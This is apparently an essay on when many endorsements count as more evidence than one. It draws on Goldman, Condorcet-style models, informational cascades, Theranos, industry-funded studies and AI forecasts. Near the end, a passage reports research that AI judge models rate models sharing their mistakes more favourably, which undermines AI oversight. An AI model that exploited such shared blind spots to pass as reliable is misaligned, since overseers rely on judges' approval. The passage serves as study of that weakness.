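A person whose hunch is yes should be 60% confident, because such hunches are one and a half times as common in the world where Philadelphia is the capital. This person will predict that 78% of people say yes (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%). A person whose hunch is no should be 80% confident of that answer, and will predict that 66% say yes. Averaging over everyone gives:

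| | Philadelphia is not the capital | Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 60% | 90% |
| Average prediction | 73% | 77% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The majority says yes in both worlds, so we can't use the majority answer to tell them apart. The average prediction of the vote always falls between 60% and 90%, so comparing it with the actual vote gives the right answer in either world.

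Giving more weight to confident voters does not always identify the right answer. When Prelec and colleagues put the Philadelphia question to people at MIT, those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no. They also prove that two questions can produce the same votes and levels of confidence even though the right answer is yes to one and no to the other, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

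They tested their method on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on trivia. The improvement on capitals may be unusually large because every question named the state's most populous city, so the obvious answer was wrong in many states.

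In the art study, voting made a shared bias worse. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority recognised this only 10% of the time. Each professional may have reasoned that most artworks are cheap, so the vote counted the same piece of knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by accepting the higher price category when only about 25% voted for it.

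The method fails if nobody has good evidence. Prelec and colleagues accept that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. They suggest asking which answer is more likely given current evidence. This is a sensible way to ask about the future of a technology, but it does not improve the evidence. The method also gains little information if people cannot predict how others will vote. In the trivia study, the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, so the method could seldom overturn the majority. People can also manipulate the method by predicting low support for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues would discourage this with a scoring system that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

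A more serious problem is that a deluded minority can look like an informed one. Suppose 8% of people wrongly believe the van's motor causes headaches and think 20% of people agree with them. Everyone else thinks only 2% believe it. The average prediction is about 3.4%, so the belief is more popular than predicted, and the method would select it as the true answer. The proof that the method works assumes people know how opinion would divide if each answer were true, and neither group here does.

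A simpler problem for the baker is that ordinary polls and sales figures do not include people's predictions about each other. She could run her own survey, but it would probably be easier to ask three owners of the van about their experience in January.

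## Whether many endorsements count as more than one

If the baker asks three owners and they all say the van can finish her round in January, she may have three pieces of evidence or only one. All three may have driven it through last winter, or only one may have, and the other two are repeating what he told them.

Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are exactly as reliable as he is, but someone who already knows his view learns nothing from theirs. Rumours work the same way if everyone passes them on uncritically.

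Goldman's argument uses likelihood ratios. Let *h* be the claim that the van can finish the round, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the endorsements of two owners. By the rules of probability,

$$\frac{P(e_1, e_2 \mid h)}{P(e_1, e_2 \mid \neg h)} = \frac{P(e_1 \mid h)}{P(e_1 \mid \neg h)} \times \frac{P(e_2 \mid e_1, h)}{P(e_2 \mid e_1, \neg h)}$$

The middle fraction is the first owner's likelihood ratio. The last fraction is what the second owner adds. It compares how likely she is to agree with him when he is right with how likely she is to agree when he is wrong.

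A follower's endorsement adds no evidence to an expert's if she is as likely to repeat his false claims as his true ones. A blind follower repeats them all, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 divided by 1. If she instead repeats 40% of his true claims and 40% of his false ones, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.4, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

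The table uses invented numbers. The baker starts at 50%, and the first owner's endorsement has a ratio of 4, which takes her to 80%.

| The second owner | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if he is wrong | Ratio she adds | Baker's confidence after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats everything he says | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Repeats 40% of what he says | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| Hears him, then checks her own mileage log | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 88% |
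| Drove through the winter and never spoke to him | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

The owner with the mileage log got the idea from the first owner, but she still had a chance to catch any mistake he made. Goldman says this partial independence is enough for her agreement to count. The same goes for a scientist who hears a colleague's reasons, looks for objections and finds that the objections fail.

A small group can also outweigh a large one. If fifty people repeat one owner's praise and two owners who drove the van separately say it fell short, the praise has a ratio of 4 and the two complaints together have a ratio of 1/16. The baker's confidence in the van should then drop from 50% to 20%.

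A listener usually won't know which endorsers have talked to each other. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Alvin Goldman that listeners may assume opinions are independent until they have evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have often learned from the same third person even if they have never influenced each other. His caution seems right for new technologies, since early opinions often go back to a few demonstrations by the maker.

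### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that such followers add nothing, and thinks the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe her prediction, a stranger has more reason to believe it. These people may know nothing about weather, but they are good judges of forecasters. Coady calls this ability meta-expertise.

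The objection is a good one, but Goldman's formula can accommodate it. Suppose the baker thinks there is an even chance that the first owner is careful. Careful owners are right 90% of the time and careless ones 50%. His endorsement then has a ratio of 2.3 and raises her confidence in the van from 50% to 70%. A neighbour has never seen the van but knows the owner, and she repeats 80% of what careful owners say and 20% of what careless ones say. If the neighbour repeats his endorsement, the baker's confidence should rise to 82%.

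The neighbour's agreement adds some evidence because it is a sign that the owner is careful, and careful owners are more often right. So she is more likely to agree when his claim is true, even though she knows nothing about vans. If the baker already knew that the owner was careful, the neighbour's agreement would add no evidence.

In *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, Alexandra (2014) finds the objection persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for their belief that people are warming the planet, they would be well placed to judge which colleagues to rely on.

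Alexandra is less convinced by Coady's claim that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads. Coady argues that people tend to drop implausible stories and pass on plausible ones, but Alexandra replies that a false story can seem plausible to people who share other false beliefs. Research has found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more accurate over time. But employees have a stake in the truth, know which colleagues are unreliable, and often include someone with first-hand information. A rumour about a battery breakthrough that spreads among strangers who hope it is true has none of these advantages.

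### Whether the agreement was predictable

Jennifer Lackey also thinks that a dependent opinion can count. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checks the answer first, or considers whether Beth is good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If he copies her blindly, his agreement is worthless as evidence, but Lackey says this is because he is being irrational and so is not Beth's equal as a source. On her view, we don't need a rule about dependence.

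Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, while Dawn judges it by head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either one. The millions say that a certain chicken is male, and Dawn says it is female. An onlooker should think the two answers are equally likely, because once one person has applied the strut method, everyone else who applies it is certain to get the same result.

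Barnett concludes that the value of a second opinion depends on whether you could have predicted the agreement. If learning Beth's opinion would have let you predict Chad's with certainty, Chad's adds nothing. This also explains Lackey's example, in which Chad considers whether Beth is reliable. You learn from his agreement that he trusts her, unless you already knew that and could have predicted he would agree.

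Two reliable people will often agree just because they are both right, and this shouldn't count against their independence. So Barnett defines complete independence as Condorcet's theorem does, conditional on whether the claim is true. If Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six and are independent in this sense, their agreement raises confidence in the claim from 83% to 96%.

Agreement can be even stronger evidence if people tend to make different mistakes. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six but are never wrong about the same question. Whenever they agree, they must be right. This is an extreme case, but a battery chemist and a delivery driver may come closer to it than two battery chemists do.

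But an opinion can be unpredictable and still worthless. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he gives the opposite answer. Nobody could predict his answer with certainty, yet someone who already knows Beth's learns from it only whether he rolled a six. It is useful to ask whether an opinion was predictable, but whether it counts depends on the likelihood ratio.

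### Thinking separately and seeing different evidence

Wright distinguishes two kinds of independence, deciding autonomously and having different perspectives. Three engineers who study the same test report in separate rooms decide autonomously, but if the report is wrong, they may all be wrong.

Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, shows how much the weight of a second opinion depends on whether the experts share evidence. Someone secretly marks one marble from an urn that is half white and half black, then puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random. An expert who sees seven white marbles in the jar will be 70% confident that the marked one is white. If another expert looks at the same jar and says 70%, a listener should stay at 70%, even if the two experts have never met. But if someone replaces the nine unmarked marbles with a fresh draw before the other expert looks,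 and that expert also sees seven white marbles in the jar, the listener should move to 84%. If the experts share about half of their evidence, Weatherson's approximation gives 77%.

When two experts are both 70% confident, the listener should sometimes be more confident than either of them, but averaging their opinions would still give 70%.

It is harder to show that deciding autonomously makes agreement more reliable. Finnur Dellsén offered a formal proof, but Wright argues that it fails. Experts who influence each other agree more often than autonomous experts, and the extra agreements could be about true claims or false ones. Dellsén assumed that the two groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim, which means all the extra agreements must be about false ones.

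Wright still thinks both kinds of independence are valuable, because they bring more critical viewpoints to a claim, which makes a mistaken consensus less likely. Experts can talk to each other and remain independent. A fleet manager who changes her mind because a chemist explained how cold affects batteries has used her own judgment. If she defers to him only because he is a chemist, the group loses any objections she might have raised.

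Even when opinions are completely independent, siding with the majority can give the wrong answer. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, imagines three equally good observers watching for sharks from separate hills. Sharks are present on 10% of days. On those days, each observer has a 5% chance of seeing a fin, and nobody sees one on other days. If one observer sees a fin and the other two see nothing, there are certainly sharks, although the majority says there are none. Similarly, one owner whose battery caught fire tells the baker more about the risk of fire than two whose batteries didn't.

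### How many experts a panel is worth

Experts often give a number instead of a yes or no, such as how many kilometres the van will go in January. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller group of independent ones.

Suppose *n* experts are equally accurate, and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*. If *r* is 0, one expert's error tells us nothing about another's. If *r* is 1, they all make the same error. Let σ² be the variance of one expert's error, which measures its typical size squared. The average of all *n* estimates has an error variance of σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*, while the average of *k* independent estimates has σ²/*k*. Setting these equal gives the effective number of experts:

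$$k = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

| Experts consulted | Worth, if *r* = 0.05 | Worth, if *r* = 0.2 | Worth, if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 4.98 | 2.0 |

Averaging experts' estimates cancels the errors they make separately but leaves the ones they share. If one expert is typically wrong by 20 kilometres, the average of a hundred independent experts would be wrong by about 2. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.2, the average would be wrong by about 9, roughly the same as the average of five independent experts. With that correlation, no number of experts is worth more than five independent ones, and for a correlation of *r* the limit is 1/*r*.

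*Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile, though it notes that the level of agreement differs greatly between fields.

To use the formula, one must know how correlated the experts' errors are, which isn't the same as how closely their estimates agree. Ten estimates within a kilometre of each other could all be right, or could all come from the same misleading test. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert panels' estimates of quantities whose true values later became known, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Some errors were also so large that averages may converge slowly, so the formula could overstate a large panel's accuracy.

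*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) works out which strategy has the best guaranteed payoff for a listener who doesn't know how the sources are correlated. With two possible states of the world and two possible actions, one such strategy is to use a single source and ignore the rest. The baker's decision fits this case if the van either works well enough in January or doesn't, and she either buys it or doesn't. But the strategy protects against the worst possible correlation, which she can usually rule out by asking the owners where they got their opinions.

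### How sensible people form a mistaken herd

People's judgments can also become dependent when they watch what others do. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this can happen even if everyone reasons well. In an informational cascade, people copy earlier choices, so their own choices stop adding information.

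Suppose the bakers in a town decide one at a time whether to buy the van, which is equally likely to be a good buy or a bad one. Each baker has a private hint that is right two-thirds of the time, and can see what earlier bakers chose but not their hints. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

1. The first baker follows her hint. Suppose she buys.
2. The second baker also buys if his hint is favourable. If it is unfavourable, it exactly cancels hers, so he tosses a coin.
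3. If both have bought, the third baker buys whatever her own hint says. The first purchase has a likelihood ratio of 2. The second has a ratio of only 1.25, since he might have tossed a coin. Together they have a ratio of 2.5, which outweighs one unfavourable hint.
4. The fourth baker can see that the third would have bought anyway, so her purchase tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

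If the first two bakers both decline, everyone after them declines by the same reasoning. If they make different choices, their hints cancel out and the third baker is in the same position as the first.

When the van is a good buy, the first two bakers both buy it with probability 2/3 × 5/6, or 5/9. They both decline with probability 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. Otherwise one buys and the other declines, and the process starts again with the same chances. Correct and mistaken herds therefore form in a ratio of 5 to 2, so the herd is wrong 2/7 of the time, or about 29%.

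When a thousand bakers have all bought the van, they are right only 71% of the time, hardly better than one baker following her own hint. If 101 of them had written down their hints and taken a majority vote, Condorcet's theorem implies that they would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The bakers had this information between them, but each had a good reason to ignore her own hint.

Such herds are also fragile. If one baker announces that her hint was unfavourable, the ratio of evidence in favour of buying falls from 2.5 to 1.25, and the next baker with an unfavourable hint will decline. If a thousand people had each tested the van, a single complaint would hardly matter.

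Coady, who defends relying on the number of endorsements in some cases, thinks the research on cascades identifies an important truth behind Goldman's principle. The model leaves out some ways of escaping a cascade. Real bakers talk to each other, and after a winter they know how the van performs. But if a technology's results take ten years to appear, early buyers may be able to report only that they bought it.

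### An experiment on popularity

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) used a music website to test how much popularity depends on copying. More than 14,000 participants could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often people in their world had downloaded each song.

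The worlds all began with the same songs and no downloads but ended up with considerably different charts, which suggests that quality alone didn't determine popularity. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among participants who couldn't see download counts, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. Popular songs were also further ahead of the rest in these worlds than among participants who couldn't see the counts. Both effects were stronger when the website listed songs in order of popularity.

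Popularity still contained some information. The songs people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well. In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the chart so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. Many of the promoted songs kept some of their false success, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

These participants could listen to a song before downloading it. People buying a new technology often cannot test what matters most, so they may rely even more on what others have chosen. However, a technology can fail in use in a way that a song cannot, and a van that fails in winter will lose customers even if it was popular before.

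### When unanimity is suspicious

Additional endorsements can also reduce confidence. *Too Good to Be True* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) explains why a large number of unanimous witnesses can be less convincing than a few. It cites a rule in ancient Jewish law that judges could not unanimously convict someone of a capital crime, because the lack of dissent suggested that something had gone wrong.

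Suppose independent reviewers each endorse 80% of vans that cope with winter and 20% of those that don't. There is also a 1% chance that the maker has sent them all specially prepared vans, in which case they will all endorse it either way. Someone who starts at 50% should respond to unanimous praise as follows:

| Reviewers, all in favour | Confidence if they are certainly independent | Confidence with a 1% chance of prepared vans |
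|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 97% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 92% |
| 20 | Over 99.99% | 68% |
| 50 | Over 99.99% | 50% |

Each reviewer has a 20% chance of disliking even a good van, so if the vans were not specially prepared for review, all twenty reviewers would endorse a good one only about 1% of the time. After twenty endorsements and no dissent, prepared vans are therefore about as likely an explanation as a good van. After fifty, they are a far more likely one, and the praise is no longer useful evidence that the van is good. Three dissenters out of twenty would have been more reassuring, because they would have suggested that the vans were not prepared.

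Gunn and colleagues' argument applies only when we would expect some honest disagreement. If twenty people read the same number plate and all report the same letters, nobody should be suspicious. The argument is most relevant to hard questions about new technologies, where well-informed people would normally disagree.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A recent case from computer science shows how experts can share a mistake without copying one another or being dishonest. In the 3-SAT problem, a computer must determine whether a list of conditions, each involving up to three yes-or-no variables, can all be satisfied at once. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time, a claim known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Roughly, this means that adding a fixed number of variables always doubles the work in the hardest cases.

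Many experts assumed that the exponential time hypothesis was true and used it to show that other problems were hard. OpenAI's AI refuted it in work released on 26 October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), after one of its internal models found the core algorithm without human input.

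The experts understood the problem and could think for themselves, but they relied on much the same evidence: decades of searching had not produced a fast enough algorithm. Suppose this failure was certain if the hypothesis was true and 30% likely if it was false. Its likelihood ratio would then be 3.3, enough to raise a 50% probability to 77%. A thousand experts reasoning from this failure, like the people who looked at the same jar of marbles, would still leave a listener at 77%.

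The many papers that used the hypothesis were not separate confirmations of it, though they could also look like endorsements. A paper proving that some problem is hard if the hypothesis is true can be correct even when the hypothesis is false. These papers did test the hypothesis a little, because a fast algorithm for any of the problems would have refuted it.

A stronger version of the hypothesis had met some dissent. In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019), the complexity theorist Ryan Williams judged it more likely false than true. None of this shows that experts were unreasonable to assume the weaker version. A claim with a 77% chance of being true is false almost a quarter of the time, and the number of people who believed this one should not have raised anyone's confidence much above 77%.

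### Second opinions from language models

Many people now put the same question to several AI models and trust an answer more when the models agree. That agreement is weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models choosing among the wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time.

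Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so part of this overlap would exist even between unrelated models. But models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors. Larger, more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. So choosing the best models for a second opinion may mean choosing ones that share more of their mistakes. Newer models could differ from those in the study, but they still learn from much of the same text.

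On a yes-or-no question, the value of two models' agreement depends on how often they are both wrong about the same question, which the 60% figure doesn't measure. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong 4% of the time, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they are both wrong 12% of the time, they are right only 86% of the time when they agree.

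*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A judge that shares another model's blind spot is likely to approve its wrong answers, so the judge's approval is weaker evidence than its own test scores would suggest. For the baker, a second model that has only read the same advertisement may add almost nothing, but one that analyses mileage logs from vans driven in January could add a good deal.

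## How interests and selection change what an endorsement shows

The baker herself chose which van owners to ask. More often, the seller of a new technology chooses whose opinions we hear. An endorsement can then be nearly worthless as evidence, even if the endorser is honest, expert and independent of everyone else.

Suppose the wristband from the earlier example is inaccurate, and its manufacturer shows it to 1,000 diabetes specialists. If only 3% like it, the manufacturer can still advertise thirty sincere endorsements from qualified people. If the wristband were accurate, perhaps 60% would endorse it, but an advertisement with room for thirty names would look the same, so the list has a likelihood ratio of 1.

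If the man with diabetes picks one of the 1,000 specialists at random and she endorses the wristband, her opinion has a ratio of 60 divided by 3, or 20. She may even be one of the thirty in the advertisement. Her answer is worth more to him because he would have heard it if she had said no. The table assumes that he starts at 10%:

| What he learns | Likelihood ratio | Chance the wristband is accurate |
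|---|---|---|
| Thirty specialists endorse it, out of an unknown number | 1 | 10% |
| A specialist he picked at random endorses it | 20 | 69% |
| A specialist he picked at random declines to | 0.4 | 4% |
| The manufacturer asked all 1,000, and thirty endorsed it | Almost 0 | Almost 0% |

In the last row, the same thirty endorsements become strong evidence against the wristband, because an accurate one would have won about 600.

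Advertisers seldom reveal how many people turned them down, but a reader can sometimes guess from the size of the field. If only forty people understood this kind of sensor, 3% would be about one person, so thirty endorsements would be impressive.

### Theranos

Theranos, a blood-testing company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, said it could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Its board of directors was one of its best advertisements. Parloff (2014), in *A singular board at Theranos*, called it perhaps the most illustrious in American corporate history in terms of public service. Reingold (2015), in *Theranos' board*, listed its twelve members, at a time when the company had a valuation of $9 billion:

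| Field | Directors |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy and defence | George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former secretaries of state; William Perry, former secretary of defence |
| US Senate | Sam Nunn; Bill Frist, who was also a heart-transplant surgeon |
| Armed forces | Admiral Gary Roughead; General James Mattis |
| Business | Dick Kovacevich, former head of the bank Wells Fargo; Riley Bechtel, former head of the engineering company Bechtel |
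| Public health | William Foege, an epidemiologist |
| Theranos | Holmes; Sunny Balwani, the company's president |

Reingold thought Theranos had chosen its directors for their government connections rather than their understanding of the technology. Kokalitcheva (2015) noted that only two of them, Foege and Frist, were physicians. A spokesperson replied that the board included an epidemiologist, a nationally recognised physician and a renowned engineer, and that a separate medical board advised the company. But the question was whether a new blood analyser gave correct results, which is not the main concern of either epidemiology or heart surgery.

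The directors had not come to Theranos independently either. Shultz met Holmes in July 2011 for a meeting planned to last ten minutes. They talked for two and a half hours, and he joined the board the same month. By 2014, nearly all the other outside directors were people he had introduced to the company.

Mattis later testified that he was "not a medical person", according to KEYT's *Former Defense Secretary James Mattis invested $85,000 in Theranos*. At his first board meeting, he saw a slide titled "Validation of Theranos", which quoted Johns Hopkins Medicine as calling the technology "novel and sound". He took this to mean that respected third parties, and not only Holmes, were vouching for it. But Johns Hopkins had never validated the device and had relied on what Theranos told it. Investors received reports with the logos of the drug companies Pfizer and Schering-Plough, but Theranos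 had written the reports, and neither drug company endorsed their conclusions. Holmes admitted at her trial that she had added the logos herself.

The directors could have learned a lot without knowing any chemistry. They could have asked how many tests ran on the company's own device (never more than 12), or how often customers at Walgreens pharmacies needed an ordinary needle in the arm (at least 40% of the time, when Theranos had promised less than 10%). They could have called Pfizer, which had told Holmes it had no foreseeable use for the device. They could have sent samples from the same patients to a hospital laboratory and compared its results with Theranos's.

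According to KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial*, Mattis said that knowing Theranos was using other companies' analysers would have "tempered my enthusiasm significantly". Kovacevich did ask whether the tests ran on the company's device, but this was after *The Wall Street Journal* had published an exposé.

Asking earlier might not have been enough. In *How Theranos Misled Me* (Parloff, 2015), the journalist who had praised the board explained how he came to report that Theranos offered more than 200 tests without a syringe. The company had shown him what looked like validation studies, but he lacked the expertise to assess them. He kept asking why some customers needed a needle, and was eventually told that his question involved trade secrets. Walgreens executives went further and gave blood for a demonstration. Theranos let them think its own device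 was testing the samples, but used another company's machine.

The people who exposed Theranos had worked in its laboratory. They included Adam Rosendorff, its former director, and two junior employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, George Shultz's grandson. Holmes tried to silence them by threatening lawsuits. After John Carreyrou's article appeared in the *Journal* in October 2015, the company's advisers suggested finding scientists to defend it in public, but according to Vanity Fair (2016), no scientist could credibly vouch for it. By the earlier calculation about an expert's silence, this lack of scientific support was strong evidence against the company. Anyone who looked at which kinds of people were missing from its list of supporters could have noticed it years earlier.

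Theranos did eventually recruit relevant experts. Parloff (2016), in *Theranos Adds Startlingly Well-Qualified Medical Board*, reported that five of six new medical advisers had been presidents or board members of the American Association for Clinical Chemistry. But by then Theranos had stopped using its device on patients and had just voided all of the device's results from 2014 and 2015, at least 50,000 in total. Specialists might well join a company in that position to help repair it, so their joining was weak evidence that the device had ever worked.

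A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and another convicted Balwani. In *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), an appeals court upheld the convictions and an order to repay $452 million.

### Who paid for the study

Interests can distort evidence even when nobody lies. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers hire regularly. Her reputation with them depends on giving strong testimony, and this may affect what she sincerely believes.

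The cancer-drug figures mentioned earlier (unfavourable conclusions in 38% of nonprofit-funded studies and 5% of company-funded ones) show how much this could matter. On the most pessimistic reading, both groups studied equally good drugs and the nonprofit studies were always right. Of every 100 drugs, 38 would then deserve an unfavourable conclusion, but company studies would give one to only 5. The other 95 would include all 62 good drugs and 33 bad ones. Learning that a company study had not reached an unfavourable conclusion should then raise a reader's confidence in a drug from 62% to just 65%. On the most optimistic reading, the companies funded better drugs, and their conclusions were as reliable as anyone's.

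A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference, so a reader could not have found the problem just by looking for badly run trials.

Companies might still have been testing better products. In a 2024 paper, the economist Tamar Oostrom avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug looked about 36% more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. Much of this gap seems to come from which trials were published, as in the thirty-names problem. A company that runs ten trials and publishes the best four can mislead readers even if it reports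 each of the four accurately.

Goldman notes that a novice can often discover who paid an expert, even when the science is too difficult to follow. He thinks a bias shared by a whole field is more serious because it is harder to see. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. If they all do this, it won't help to ask a second researcher or to check whether one of them has an unusual conflict of interest. This matters for an emerging technology because nearly everyone who studies it benefits if the public thinks it is important.

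### Builders as witnesses

Artificial intelligence is the clearest current case of a technology whose builders know the most about it and have the most to gain from it. The Forecasting Research Institute compared public predictions by the heads of AI companies with forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people in industry.

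In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected human-level AI later, in perhaps five to ten years. Later in 2025, the average expert on the panel gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. Amodei also said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030.

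Some of this gap may come from how the two sides expressed themselves. Amodei's "could" is compatible with thinking that high unemployment is unlikely, whereas the panel had to give numbers. The leaders' most striking remarks are also the ones people quote.

A survey by Anthropic avoids these problems by asking two groups mostly the same questions. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

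The difference in answer options probably widened the first gap a little. The public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, according to a Korean summary (Park 2026, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*). The researchers left these people out of the percentages. Counting them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The 1,334 staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

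One reading of the survey is that the staff have better information, because they build the models and use them all day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected more unemployment. These results suggest that the two groups have seen different things but reason about them in similar ways.

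The staff may instead be biased. Their company is worth more if investors expect rapid progress, and it began presenting its shares to investors on 10 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. This can affect even employees who are not cynical, because people like to believe that their work will matter a great deal, and most of their colleagues believe it too.

I think a third explanation, selection, accounts for part of the gap. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. People who expected little from AI had less reason to apply there, so employees' forecasts might have been far above the public's on their first day. We could test this by asking new employees for their forecasts in their first week and again a year later. If the forecasts started high and stayed the same, neither inside information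 nor share prices would explain them.

Park says the two groups also largely agreed about what AI could already do. So the staff's advantage cannot simply be knowledge of present abilities that the public has missed. They may still know more about how quickly those abilities are improving. In a repeat survey in September, the share of US adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, but most of the gap with the staff remained.

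The Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry experts on the expert panel and those of computer scientists, economists or policy experts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, which is about 8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This counts against the idea that working in the industry makes people's forecasts much too optimistic, but also against the idea that it gives them much better information, since that should have made their forecasts different too. However, only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the panel is weaker evidence about people who see the newest models.

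The staff's 91% is probably some evidence of rapid progress. It is much weaker evidence than 1,200 independent experts would provide, because one employer selected all the staff and gave them similar experiences and a similar stake in the answer.

### Open letters and surveys

Open letters have the same weakness as the list of thirty specialists. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also signed.

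The third winner, Yann LeCun, did not sign. He said that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. The three winners are a tiny group, but we know how all of them responded. We cannot tell from the letter how many people in the whole field saw it and refused to sign.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. Two Turing Award winners are enough to refute the claim that no serious scientist worries about extinction from AI, however many others declined to sign. But the letter is poor evidence that most AI researchers worry about it, and a survey is better. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was typically 5%. So the worry was common, but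 many researchers thought the risk was small.

Selection can also bias surveys. Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more or less willing than others to answer. But readers can at least judge from the response rate how large the problem could be.

A signature also shows less about what someone thinks than a questionnaire does. A person who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both sign the 2023 statement. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports on 2024 surveys of AI experts and 5,410 US adults, and on long interviews with some of the experts. The experts were far more positive than the public about AI's potential, but both groups worried about lax government oversight. Someone who knew only the 2023 statement might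 not have guessed that experts were the more positive group. Their wish for more oversight might also have been hard to guess from their optimism alone.

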